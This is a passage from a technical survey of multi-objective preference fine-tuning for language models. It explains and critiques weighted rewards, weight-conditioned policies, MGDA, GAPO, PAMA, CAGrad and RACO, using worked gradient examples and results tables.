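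Even a developer who knows the right weights may find that they have little effect. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correct mathematical answers at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. The share of overlong answers on AIME changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points with either GRPO or GDPO, and the second reduction didn't always make answers longer. The share clearly rose only when the weight fell to 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being the easier objective. The model learned to write short answers within about 100 steps, with some loss of correctness, even when length counted for less.

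GRPO's normalisation probably contributes. If all the responses in a group are correct, only the length reward differs between them. Multiplying that reward by 0.5 halves both the differences and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. In such groups, changing the weight on length has no effect unless it is set to zero.

Changing the formula worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to responses that were also correct, so a short wrong answer earned nothing. For the 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untuned model's 55.4%. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. With GRPO, the same change raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% and overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Lowering the weight on the new length reward then lengthened answers steadily, as a developer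 would expect. For two rewards worth 0 or 1, the new length reward is their product, so this is another case where a nonlinear formula did better than a plain sum.

### One model for every setting

A developer who cannot predict the effect of the weights has to try several settings, and each normally needs its own training run. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. Testing weights in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs for two objectives. Even with coarser steps of 0.2, it takes 21 runs for three objectives, 56 for four and 126 for five.

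*Weight-conditioned* policies avoid this by taking the weights as an input. Panacea, Zhong and colleagues' method, builds them into the model's parameters. It starts from low-rank adaptation, which freezes each of the model's large weight matrices $W_0$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + U\,\Sigma\,V^\top, \qquad \Sigma = \text{diag}(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k,\; s\lambda_1,\dots,s\lambda_m)$$

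The columns of $U$ and $V$ are directions in which training can change the matrix, and the entries of $\Sigma$ set the size of the change in each direction. The first $k$ entries are trained values that stay the same for every choice of user weights. The last $m$ are the user's weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ on the objectives, times a trained scale $s$. During training, each batch uses randomly chosen weights, both in the model and in the sum being maximised. Afterwards, a user can change the weights without further training.

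Zhong and colleagues compared Panacea with *rewarded soups*, which, like DPO soups, averages the parameters of single-objective models. With reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness, Panacea's hypervolume was 915 and that of rewarded soups was 517 for one starting model, and the figures were 840 and 519 for another. With DPO the differences were small (0.322 against 0.319, and 0.337 against 0.318). Replacing the trained scale $s$ with any of the fixed values they tried made the front much worse. In a test with ten objectives, such as humour, formality and conciseness, Panacea's hypervolume was 0.12 and that of rewarded soups was 0.01. That test used supervised fine-tuning on responses written to show each quality, so it measures how well the model imitates ten styles more than how well it resolves conflicts between preferences.

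COS-DPO (2024) also conditions the model on the weights and trains it with DPO losses. Lee, Cho and Park's method, covered in the first section, writes the weights into the prompt.

This answers the complaint about cost well, but only partly answers the one about meaning. A weight of 0.6 is no easier to interpret than before, but users can now see what it produces and adjust it, the kind of choice Roijers and colleagues recommend. The model still optimises a weighted sum for each setting, so it cannot learn to prefer R in the example with P, Q and R.

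Adjustable weights also raise the question of who may adjust them. Zhong and colleagues asked Panacea about ways to steal a car. It refused when all the weight was on harmlessness and gave instructions when all the weight was on helpfulness. They suggest that children need very safe assistants while chemists can have more helpful ones. But a public service could hardly let its users set the weight on harmlessness to zero, so the developer would still have to choose a minimum.

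### Is one reward enough?

These objections stem from an older dispute about whether a single number can express every goal. Roijers and colleagues trace one side of it to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, the idea that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that some goals need a reward with several components, and that building powerful agents around a single number is unsafe.

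The two papers partly address different questions. The reward hypothesis requires only that some suitable reward exists, not that a developer can find it by adding a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score. Rewarding each response by the lower of its two scores fits the hypothesis, as does withholding the length reward from wrong answers. For goals that concern one response at a time, much of the evidence against weighted sums is therefore consistent with Silver and colleagues' position.

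Goals that concern a policy's average behaviour are a real difficulty for it. Suppose the developer wants the smaller of the two *average* scores to be as high as possible. In the example, the only best policy answers P half the time and Q half the time. But if each response $y$ has a fixed reward $r(y)$, a policy's expected reward is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;\le\; \max_y r(y)$$

so a mixture never earns more than the best single response in it. A fixed reward can make the mixture tie with P and Q, but without a KL penalty it cannot make the mixture the only best policy. The same is true of the circle of responses A, B and C, where the von Neumann winner gives each a third of the time. Self-play can aim for that policy because a response's win rate, which serves as its reward, changes as the opponent changes.

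A developer might want the most helpful model whose average harm score stays below a limit. Training with a fixed penalty weight on harm can produce such a model only if someone first finds the right weight, which depends on the model and on the prompts it receives. Even with that weight, several policies may earn the same reward, and some of them may exceed the limit.

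## Finding an update that improves every objective

Training on a weighted sum combines the objectives before computing a single gradient. Another family of methods computes a separate gradient for each objective and looks for a step that improves all of them. In the basic version, the developer sets no weights, because the algorithm calculates them from the gradients at each step.

### When gradients conflict

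Let $g_i = \nabla_\theta L_i$ be the gradient of objective $i$'s loss. If training changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta d$, where $d$ is a direction and $\eta$ a small step size, then each loss changes by approximately

$$L_i(\theta - \eta d) - L_i(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_i^\top d$$

Loss $i$ therefore falls if $g_i^\top d$ is positive and rises if it is negative. Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, say that two vectors *conflict* if their inner product is negative. When two gradients conflict, using one of them as $d$ raises the other's loss.

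An example with two parameters is enough to show the problem. Suppose the gradients are $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their inner product is −4, so they conflict. Their plain average is $(1.5, 0.5)$, and its inner products with the two gradients are 6 and −1. A step against the average therefore lowers the first loss by $6\eta$ and raises the second by $\eta$. The first gradient is almost three times as long as the second, so it largely determines the average.

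Some steps lower both losses despite the conflict. For example, a step against $(0.1, 1)$ lowers the first by $0.4\eta$ and the second by $0.9\eta$. With two objectives, such a step exists unless one gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions, as they do for the serial-killer pair.

### MGDA and the shortest vector

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds a direction that improves every objective whenever one exists. Désidéri introduced it in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (2012) for problems with several smooth criteria. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) also credits Fliege and Svaiter (2000).

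At each step, MGDA considers every weighted average of the gradients and picks the shortest:

$$d = \sum_i \lambda_i^* g_i, \qquad \lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda}\Big\|\sum_i \lambda_i g_i\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with } \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

The algorithm then takes a step against $d$ and computes new gradients. If $d$ is zero, the gradients cancel and the current point is Pareto critical, so it stops.

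The shortest weighted average of the gradients, $d$, satisfies $g_i^\top d \ge \|d\|^2$ for every objective. If some gradient had $g_i^\top d < \|d\|^2$, moving a little way from $d$ towards $g_i$ would give a shorter weighted average, which is impossible because $d$ is already the shortest. So unless $d$ is zero, a small enough step along $-d$ lowers every loss. All the losses with a positive weight fall at the same rate, $\|d\|^2$.

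For two objectives, the weight on the first gradient is

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{\|g_2\|^2 - g_1^\top g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}$$

and the second gets $1-\lambda_1$. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, MGDA uses 0 or 1 instead.

In the example, $\lambda_1 = (2+4)/26 \approx 0.23$, so the second gradient gets a weight of 0.77. The resulting direction is about $(0.154, 0.769)$. Its inner product with each gradient is 0.615, so both losses fall at that rate.

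If the second gradient were $(1, 1)$, the two would not conflict and the formula would give −0.2, so MGDA would follow the second gradient alone. This would lower the first loss at a rate of 4 and the second at a rate of 2.

*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) derives the same step from a different problem:

$$-d = \arg\min_{v}\,\max_i\,\Big\{g_i^\top v + \tfrac12\|v\|^2\Big\}$$

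Here $v$ is the change in the parameters, and the maximum corresponds to the loss that improves least. Among all steps of the same length, MGDA therefore takes the one that makes the smallest improvement as large as possible.

The weights apply to one step only. If the first gradient later shrinks to $(1, 0)$ while the second stays the same, the weight on the first rises from 0.23 to 0.6. MGDA therefore satisfies the first two meanings of "without scalarisation", since it needs neither a blended reward model nor weights fixed in advance. It doesn't clearly satisfy the strictest meaning, because each update is still the gradient of a weighted sum, although the weights come from a rule designed to keep every loss from increasing.

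### Why the smallest gradient dominates

Equal rates of improvement allow an almost finished objective to slow the others. Suppose the second loss is close to its minimum and its gradient has shrunk to $(-0.1, 0.1)$, while the first gradient is still $(4, 0)$. MGDA now gives the first gradient a weight of only 0.025, and the first loss falls about 65 times more slowly than before, although its gradient hasn't changed. Since $d$ is the shortest weighted average, it cannot be longer than the shortest gradient, so, as Quinton and Rey point out, the whole update approaches zero if any one gradient does.

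The effect also depends on the units of each loss. Multiplying the first loss in the original example by ten cuts its weight from 0.23 to 0.025, and the loss, measured in its original units, then falls about six times more slowly. A developer who rescales a reward model's output therefore changes the trade-off, even though MGDA has no weights to set.

MGDA can even stop early when the objectives don't conflict. Take a model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and the losses $L_1 = a^2$ and $L_2 = b^2$, which are both zero at $(0, 0)$. If training starts at $(1, 5)$, the losses are 1 and 25. With very small steps they fall by equal amounts, so when the first is close to 0, the second is still about 24. By then the first gradient has almost vanished, so progress on the second loss nearly stops. Training on the average of the two losses would have reached $(0, 0)$.

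### GAPO: rescaling the gradients

The standard remedy is to rescale the gradients before looking for the shortest vector. This idea is older than its use in language models. *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) for Pareto-Front Identification* describes an earlier variant, MGDA-II, that uses a special normalisation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, brought rescaling to preference fine-tuning with a method called GAPO. (They are a different group from the one behind SIPO.)

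GAPO uses a separate reward model for each objective. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward models score the answers, and each set of scores gives a gradient. GAPO then divides each gradient by a power of its own length:

$$\tilde g_i = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p}, \qquad p = 1 \text{ or } 2$$

It uses the shortest weighted average of these rescaled gradients as the update direction. With $p=1$, all the gradients have length one. With $p=2$, the longest gradients become the shortest, which reverses the original dominance.

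Li and colleagues prove that the resulting direction improves every objective unless the policy is already Pareto critical. They show that, for objectives with positive weights, the rate of improvement is proportional to $\|g_i\|^p$. The table applies each rule to the gradients $(4, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The directions differ in length, so only the ratio between the two rates can be compared across rows.

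| Rule | Direction | Rate at which loss 1 falls | Rate at which loss 2 falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1.5, 0.5) | 6 | −1 (it rises) |
| MGDA | (0.154, 0.769) | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | (0.146, 0.354) | 0.586 | 0.207 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | (0.077, 0.115) | 0.308 | 0.038 |

GAPO thus lets the objective with the longer gradient improve faster while the other still improves. This helps if a longer gradient means that the objective has more room to improve, but the gradient may be longer only because its reward model uses a larger scale.

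With two objectives and $p=1$, the rescaled vectors have equal length, so their shortest weighted average is always the midpoint, with a weight of one half on each. There is therefore no need to solve the shortest-vector problem, because rescaling the vectors and averaging them gives the same result.

This matters because the paper gives two update rules. The main text applies the weights to the rescaled gradients, as in the table. The appendix applies them to the original losses, which for $p=1$ means training on an equally weighted sum. In the example, this again gives the update $(1.5, 0.5)$, which increases the second loss. The proofs cover only the rule in the main text.

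To save memory, Li and colleagues choose the weights using only the gradients of the model's last layer. This also weakens the theory, because a step that should lower every loss through that layer may still raise one through the others. They claim in their abstract that the method converges towards a Pareto optimal solution, but they prove only that a common direction of improvement exists at points that are not Pareto critical.

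### Adding the user's preferences

GAPO has no setting for users who care more about one objective than another. Li and colleagues therefore added a second version, P-GAPO, which drops the shortest-vector problem. It scales every gradient to length one and adds them up with the user's weights:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\sum_i w_i\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}$$

The weights now mean roughly the same thing whatever the units of the rewards. However, P-GAPO no longer guarantees that every objective improves, so a user's stated preference can bring back the conflict that MGDA was designed to avoid. In the example, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 lower both losses, but weights of 0.6 and 0.4 raise the second one slightly, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 raise it clearly.

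### How well GAPO worked

Li and colleagues trained a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy. The rewards came from Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, with the sign of the cost reversed so that higher scores are better on both objectives. They used the same models to score responses to two sets of test prompts, one from PKU-SafeRLHF and one from HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants.

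| Method | Helpfulness, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
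| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

Fast RL is an earlier method that adjusts the reward weights during training. Both versions of GAPO beat Fast RL and plain MGDA on all four measures. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, rescaling with $p=1$ raised MGDA's harmlessness score by two points and barely raised its helpfulness score.

The comparison with Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues' method, is less fair. Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. The starting model already met that limit, so Li and colleagues suspect that the weight on harmlessness fell quickly. If so, Safe RLHF's low harmlessness score reflects its target more than its ability to optimise.

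The same reward models supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so the table doesn't show whether the policies exploited those models' errors. GPT-4o separately judged responses to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It rated $p=1$ well above $p=2$, although the reward models had scored $p=2$ slightly higher on helpfulness.

The table also has no row for an ordinary weighted sum, which Li and colleagues compared only with P-GAPO. They tried weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on helpfulness. P-GAPO usually did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Both did better than rewarded soups at all four weights.

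### Scaling by the loss

Scaling every gradient to length one has the drawback that an almost optimised objective counts as much as one that has barely improved. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) proposes dividing each gradient by its loss instead, solving the shortest-vector problem for $g_i/L_i$, and applying the resulting weights to the original gradients. An objective with a high loss but a short gradient gets more weight, because it probably still has much room to improve.

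They illustrate this with two losses that share a minimum at $(0, 1)$. The second loss is zero on a circle and rises steeply on either side of it. Plain MGDA stalls on the circle, where the second gradient vanishes, before reaching the shared minimum. MGDA-Decoupled comes within 0.01 of that point in 265 steps, the version with gradients of length one takes 319, and a plain average takes 1,201.

The formula from Vári-Kakas and colleagues doesn't guarantee a direction that improves every objective, although they describe the direction that way. Suppose the gradients are again $(4, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and the losses are 4 and 1. The weights are then 0.6 and 0.4, and the direction is $(2, 0.4)$, which raises the second loss. As with the rule in GAPO's appendix, the problem is that weights that balance one set of vectors don't balance another.

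Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested MGDA-Decoupled on DPO losses for four objectives from UltraFeedback: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the best responses in the dataset, and each model's score was its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses. For two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, MGDA-Decoupled scored 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points higher than equal weights on each objective. The gain is small, but as the researchers note, these four objectives often agree. Objectives that conflict more, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, would be a harder test.

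### PAMA: replacing the gradients with advantages

Finding the shortest vector requires a full gradient for each objective and the inner product of every pair of gradients, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids this with a method called PAMA, which replaces each gradient with a single number.

In PPO, each reward gives every token its own advantage, which is positive if the result was better than expected. For one token, the gradients for different rewards all point along the same line, because each reward affects the parameters only through that token's probability $\pi$. This gives an upper bound on the length that MGDA minimises:

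$$\Big\|\sum_i c_i \nabla_\theta L_i\Big\|^2 \;\le\; \Big(\sum_i c_i A_i\Big)^2 \Big\|\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big\|^2$$

Here $A_i$ is the token's advantage on objective $i$, set to zero once the policy has raised the token's probability beyond PPO's limit. The weights $c_i$ don't affect the last factor, so PAMA minimises only $(\sum_i c_i A_i)^2$. This problem is convex, and at its solution the weighted sum is the number closest to zero between the smallest and largest advantages. Finding it takes a number of operations proportional to the number of objectives, regardless of the model's size.

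Before this step, PAMA replaces every negative advantage with zero, a change that He and Maghsudi call Noon PPO, for "no negative". The closest number to zero is then always the smallest advantage. A token with advantages of 3 and 1 gets an update of size 1, and a token with advantages of 3 and −2 gets none. Applied to each token, the whole procedure amounts to

$$A = \max\big(0,\ \min_i A_i'\big)$$

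where $A_i'$ is the advantage before the change. PAMA therefore makes a token more likely only if it is better than expected on every objective. Like the previous section's rule that rewards a response by its smaller score, this is a nonlinear scalarisation, although its derivation starts from MGDA.

### Does PAMA reach a Pareto critical point?

He and Maghsudi claim that PAMA converges to a Pareto critical point if the gradients change smoothly, the learning rate is small enough, and the rewards have a finite limit. However, they analyse one token's probability at a time. They leave out the average over responses and state that this doesn't affect the derivation.

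If PAMA applies its rule to each response separately, it can stop updating a policy that could still improve on every objective. Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often, with scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0). Its average score is 3.3 on each objective. The first response has a negative advantage on the second objective, the second response has one on the first objective, and the third has one on both, so PAMA makes no update for any of them. But giving the third response less often and the other two more often would raise both averages. The policy therefore isn't Pareto critical, and MGDA with the full gradients would keep improving it.

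The proof also does not guarantee progress on every objective. The progress it guarantees on each loss is proportional to the difference between that objective's advantage and the smallest advantage, which is zero for the objective with the smallest advantage.

The experiments covered three models, and longer responses were one of the two goals each time. GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, learned to write long and positive film reviews. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, learned to give long and funny answers, and Llama-2-7B long and harmless ones. These were the average rewards on test prompts for the smallest and the largest model:

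| Method | Sentiment, GPT-2 | Length, GPT-2 | Harmlessness, Llama-2 | Length, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA-UB | 1.47 | 1.19 | −0.28 | 9.08 |
| Fixed weighted sum | 1.62 | 1.23 | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| PAMA | 2.32 | 1.42 | 0.44 | 3.14 |

For GPT-2, PAMA clearly did best on both objectives, and He and Maghsudi repeated that experiment with eight random seeds. They ran the larger models with one seed each. With Llama-2, PAMA's answers were the most harmless but also the shortest, at about 440 characters compared with 1,270 for MGDA-UB. None of the three methods dominates another with Llama-2, so the results don't support the claim that PAMA "effectively optimizes both harmlessness and length".

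The baselines are also weak. The weighted sum used fixed weights, so it shows only one of the trade-offs a weighted sum can reach. MGDA-UB was originally an approximation to MGDA that uses gradients with respect to a model's internal representation, but He and Maghsudi's version applies PAMA's own formula to ordinary advantages. If both methods choose weights token by token, they differ mainly on tokens that are worse than expected on every objective, which MGDA-UB makes less likely and PAMA ignores. The comparison therefore tests the effect of removing negative advantages and provides little evidence about MGDA with real gradients.

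### What a Pareto critical end point promises

Unlike minimising a weighted sum, plain MGDA guarantees that no loss ever rises if the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough. The final model is therefore at least as good as the starting model on every training loss.

The end point is Pareto critical, but it may still be far from Pareto optimal. In the example with $a^2$ and $b^2$, every point with $a = 0$ is Pareto critical, but $(0, 0)$ dominates all the others. Quinton and Rey note that this can happen even when every loss is convex. Their method removes the conflicting part of each gradient and averages the results. For $(4, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, this gives $(1, 1.5)$, which lowers the losses at rates of 4 and 0.5. When the gradients don't conflict, the method follows their plain average, so it reaches $(0, 0)$ in the example. They prove that the method converges to the Pareto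 front for smooth convex losses, provided that the front and the method's weights remain bounded. A language model's losses aren't convex in its parameters, so this stronger result doesn't apply either.

Exact gradients are also unrealistic because language models learn from small batches, and a step that improves every loss on one batch may worsen some of them on the full dataset. *A stochastic multiple gradient descent algorithm* extends MGDA to objectives that are averages over random data, an extension that needed its own convergence proof. Even with exact gradients, the guarantee would cover only the training losses, and a lower DPO loss or a higher reward doesn't always mean a better answer.

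Reaching the Pareto front would also not determine which trade-off the model ends up with. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and two losses, $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$. Every value from −1 to 1 is Pareto optimal. If training starts at 3, MGDA decreases $\theta$ to 1, where the first loss is zero and the second is 4. If it starts at −3, it ends at −1, with the losses reversed. If it starts at 0.5, $\theta$ never changes. Minimising the plain average of the losses leads to $\theta = 0$ from any starting point, where both losses are 1.

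For a language model, MGDA usually starts from a fine-tuned model that the developer already has, and that model's strengths influence which solution MGDA reaches. The path also depends on the scale of the rewards and the normalisation method. Vári-Kakas and colleagues saw signs of this with Qwen2.5-0.5B. MGDA-Decoupled did better at following instructions, while the version with gradients of length one did better on the other three objectives, although the differences were about one percentage point or less. They conclude that such trade-offs are inherent to the algorithms.

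MGDA has no setting for a developer who wants a more harmless model than it produces. P-GAPO provides one but no longer guarantees that every objective improves. CAGrad and RACO start from an average or weighted gradient and adjust it to reduce conflict between the objectives.

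## Correcting a weighted update when objectives conflict

A developer who wants a particular trade-off can start from a weighted gradient and change it only enough to protect the objective it would harm. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) works this way. Liu, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) for networks that learn several tasks at once. They started from the plain average of the tasks' gradients and noted that the gradient of another objective could replace the average.

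Chen and colleagues applied this idea to preference fine-tuning in RACO (Reward-free Alignment for Conflicted Objectives), which appeared at ICML 2026. RACO gives each objective its own DPO loss and starts from the gradient that the user's weights produce.

### Searching around the weighted gradient

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of objective $i$'s loss and $w_i$ the user's weight on it. The weighted gradient is $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$, and ordinary weighted training steps against it. CAGrad looks for a better direction $d$ close to $g_0$:

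$$\max_{d}\,\min_i\; g_i^\top d \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

The minimum finds the loss that improves least, and the maximum makes that loss improve as much as possible. The constant $c$ sets the size of the region that CAGrad searches. At $c = 0$, the method is ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss. As $c$ grows without limit, the update direction approaches MGDA's and the user's weights lose their influence.

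A direction has as many entries as the model has parameters, so searching for it directly would be impractical. CAGrad searches for a set of mixing weights $p$ instead, with one number per objective. Let $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$, where the $p_i$ are never negative and add up to one. For a given $p$, the direction that makes $G_p^\top d$ largest starts at $g_0$ and goes as far as the limit allows towards $G_p$. This leaves a much smaller problem:

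$$p^* = \arg\min_p\,\big\{G_p^\top g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|\big\}, \qquad d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G_{p^*}}{\|G_{p^*}\|}$$

With two objectives, finding these *correction weights* takes little more than solving a quadratic equation. Computing a separate gradient for each objective takes far more computation.

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the previous section's gradients, $(4, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, give a weighted gradient of $(3, 0.2)$. A step against it lowers the first loss at a rate of 12 and raises the second at a rate of 2.80. With $c = 0.4$, CAGrad may move this direction by up to 1.20. Any direction within that distance is worse for the second loss than for the first, so the correction weights are 0 and 1, and the correction points along $(-1, 1)$. The result is about $(2.15, 1.05)$. The first loss now falls at a rate of 8.60, but the second still rises at a rate of 1.10.

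CAGrad therefore reduces a conflict but does not always remove it. In this example, the second loss rises unless $c$ is at least 0.66, even though MGDA would find a direction that lowers both losses.

### RACO's update

Chen and colleagues worried that CAGrad would overcorrect in language models. Gradients are noisy in models with billions of parameters, and a correction that always helps the worst-off objective may favour one to which the user gave little weight. RACO therefore limits each objective's correction weight to the weight the user gave it.

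In each training step, RACO draws a batch of preference pairs and computes the DPO loss and its gradient for each objective. It then forms $g_0$ and finds $p$ as CAGrad does. The remaining steps are

$$\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i), \qquad \tilde G = \sum_i \tilde p_i\, g_i, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\tilde G$ is zero, RACO uses $g_0$ without a correction.

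In the example, clipping reduces the second correction weight from 1 to 0.2 but doesn't affect the update. Because the other correction weight is zero, clipping changes only the correction's length, and dividing by $\|\tilde G\|$ restores it. With two objectives, clipping matters only when both correction weights are positive and differ from the user's weights.

Reversing the user's weights to 0.2 and 0.8 gives such a case. The correction weights are then about 0.32 and 0.68, and clipping reduces the first to 0.2. The table shows both cases with $c = 0.4$.

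| User's weights | Method | Direction | Rate at which loss 1 falls | Rate at which loss 2 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | Weighted gradient | (3, 0.2) | 12 | −2.80 (it rises) |
| 0.8, 0.2 | CAGrad and RACO | (2.15, 1.05) | 8.60 | −1.10 (it rises) |
| 0.2, 0.8 | Weighted gradient | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | CAGrad | (0.21, 1.04) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | RACO | (0.05, 1.12) | 0.22 | 1.06 |

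In the last two rows, clipping works as Chen and colleagues intended. CAGrad improves both losses equally, although the user cares four times as much about the second. RACO puts most of the improvement into the second loss.

Clipping fails to limit the correction when all of it goes to one objective. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, RACO's update is then $0.8\,g_1 + 1.05\,g_2$, so the second objective counts for more than the first in that step. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that the clipped correction "does not upweight any objective beyond its assigned importance".

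### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Let $\mathcal{L}_w = \sum_i w_i \mathcal{L}_i$ be the weighted sum of the DPO losses. Chen and colleagues' first theorem concerns the points that RACO's parameters approach as training continues. Each of these is Pareto critical and also a critical point of $\mathcal{L}_w$, meaning that the weighted gradient is zero there. If training starts from parameters $\theta_0$ and runs for $T$ steps, the smallest squared length that the weighted gradient has reached along the way is at most

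$$\frac{2}{1-c^2}\cdot\frac{\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)}{\eta T}$$

The theorem requires $c < 1$, smoothly changing gradients and a small enough learning rate. The correction is then always shorter than $g_0$ and cannot cancel it, so every step lowers the weighted loss until the weighted gradient is zero. At that point, the separate gradients, multiplied by the user's weights, sum to zero, so the point is also Pareto critical.

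This gives the user more control than MGDA. With the losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$ from the previous section, MGDA can stop anywhere between −1 and 1, depending on where it starts. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, RACO always ends at $\theta = 0.6$. Unlike MGDA, however, RACO may increase an individual loss along the way.

But gradient descent on the weighted sum also ends at 0.6, and it has the same guarantee with a better bound, because the bound is smallest at $c = 0$, where there is no correction. The bound is 1.19 times as large at $c = 0.4$ and 2.78 times as large at $c = 0.8$. The proof uses only the length of the correction, so it would also hold for a correction in a random direction. The theorem shows that the correction does no lasting harm to the weighted loss. This is a reason to consider RACO safe to use, but not to expect better results from it.

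The proof also assumes gradients over the full dataset. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theorem for the small batches used in practice, where noise affects both the gradients and the clipping.

The second theorem in the RACO paper compares RACO with unclipped CAGrad for two objectives. When clipping has an effect, it turns the correction towards $g_0$, which increases the guaranteed fall in the weighted loss at that step. The paper calls this acceleration. However, the same reasoning favours a correction exactly along $g_0$, which would only lengthen the ordinary weighted step.

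Their own small example illustrates this. It has two prompts with two responses each, and the objectives disagree about both pairs. The weights are 0.05 and 0.95. These are the losses after 100 steps:

| Method | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted gradient | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

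RACO is closer than CAGrad to the user's goal, but the plain weighted gradient is closest. In this example, the lowest weighted loss any policy can reach is about 0.199. All three methods would eventually reach it, because the weighted loss has only one critical point.

### When the path makes a difference

RACO can therefore take a different path from a weighted sum, which matters if training stops early, and it may reach a different critical point if there are several. A language model's loss probably has many, and developers rarely train until the gradient vanishes.

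Liu, Liu and colleagues constructed a two-parameter problem in which the path taken during training matters a great deal. The parameters must follow the floor of a steep valley, and one task's gradient is much larger than the other's. They trained from five starting points with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. From two of these points, training on the average loss bounced between the valley walls without advancing along the floor. CAGrad and MGDA reached the Pareto set from all five. MGDA stopped on reaching the set, whereas CAGrad kept moving towards the lowest average loss.

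The example shows that a corrected path can reach a better point than plain descent on the weighted sum, even when the developer wants to minimise exactly that sum. It does not show whether preference fine-tuning contains such valleys, so the case for RACO depends on experiments.

### The two baselines

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with weighted-loss DPO and AMoPO. Weighted-loss DPO is the more informative baseline because it minimises $\mathcal{L}_w$ directly, which makes it RACO with $c = 0$, so any difference between the two must come from the correction. Chen and colleagues attribute weighted-loss DPO to *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), which introduced MODPO. However, MODPO's loss also contains rewards for the other objectives, so MODPO needs reward models that weighted-loss DPO does not.

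AMoPO (Adaptive Multi-objective Preference Optimization) needs neither reward models nor a reference model. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, add the name of an objective and the response's score on it to the prompt, which gives a separate prompt $x_k$ for each objective $k$. Let $q_k(y)$ be the average log-probability of the tokens in response $y$, given the prompt $x_k$. The loss is

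$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AMoPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k \log\sigma\big(\beta\,(q_k(y_w) - q_k(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

Averaging over the tokens stops long responses from scoring badly just because each extra token lowers their total probability.

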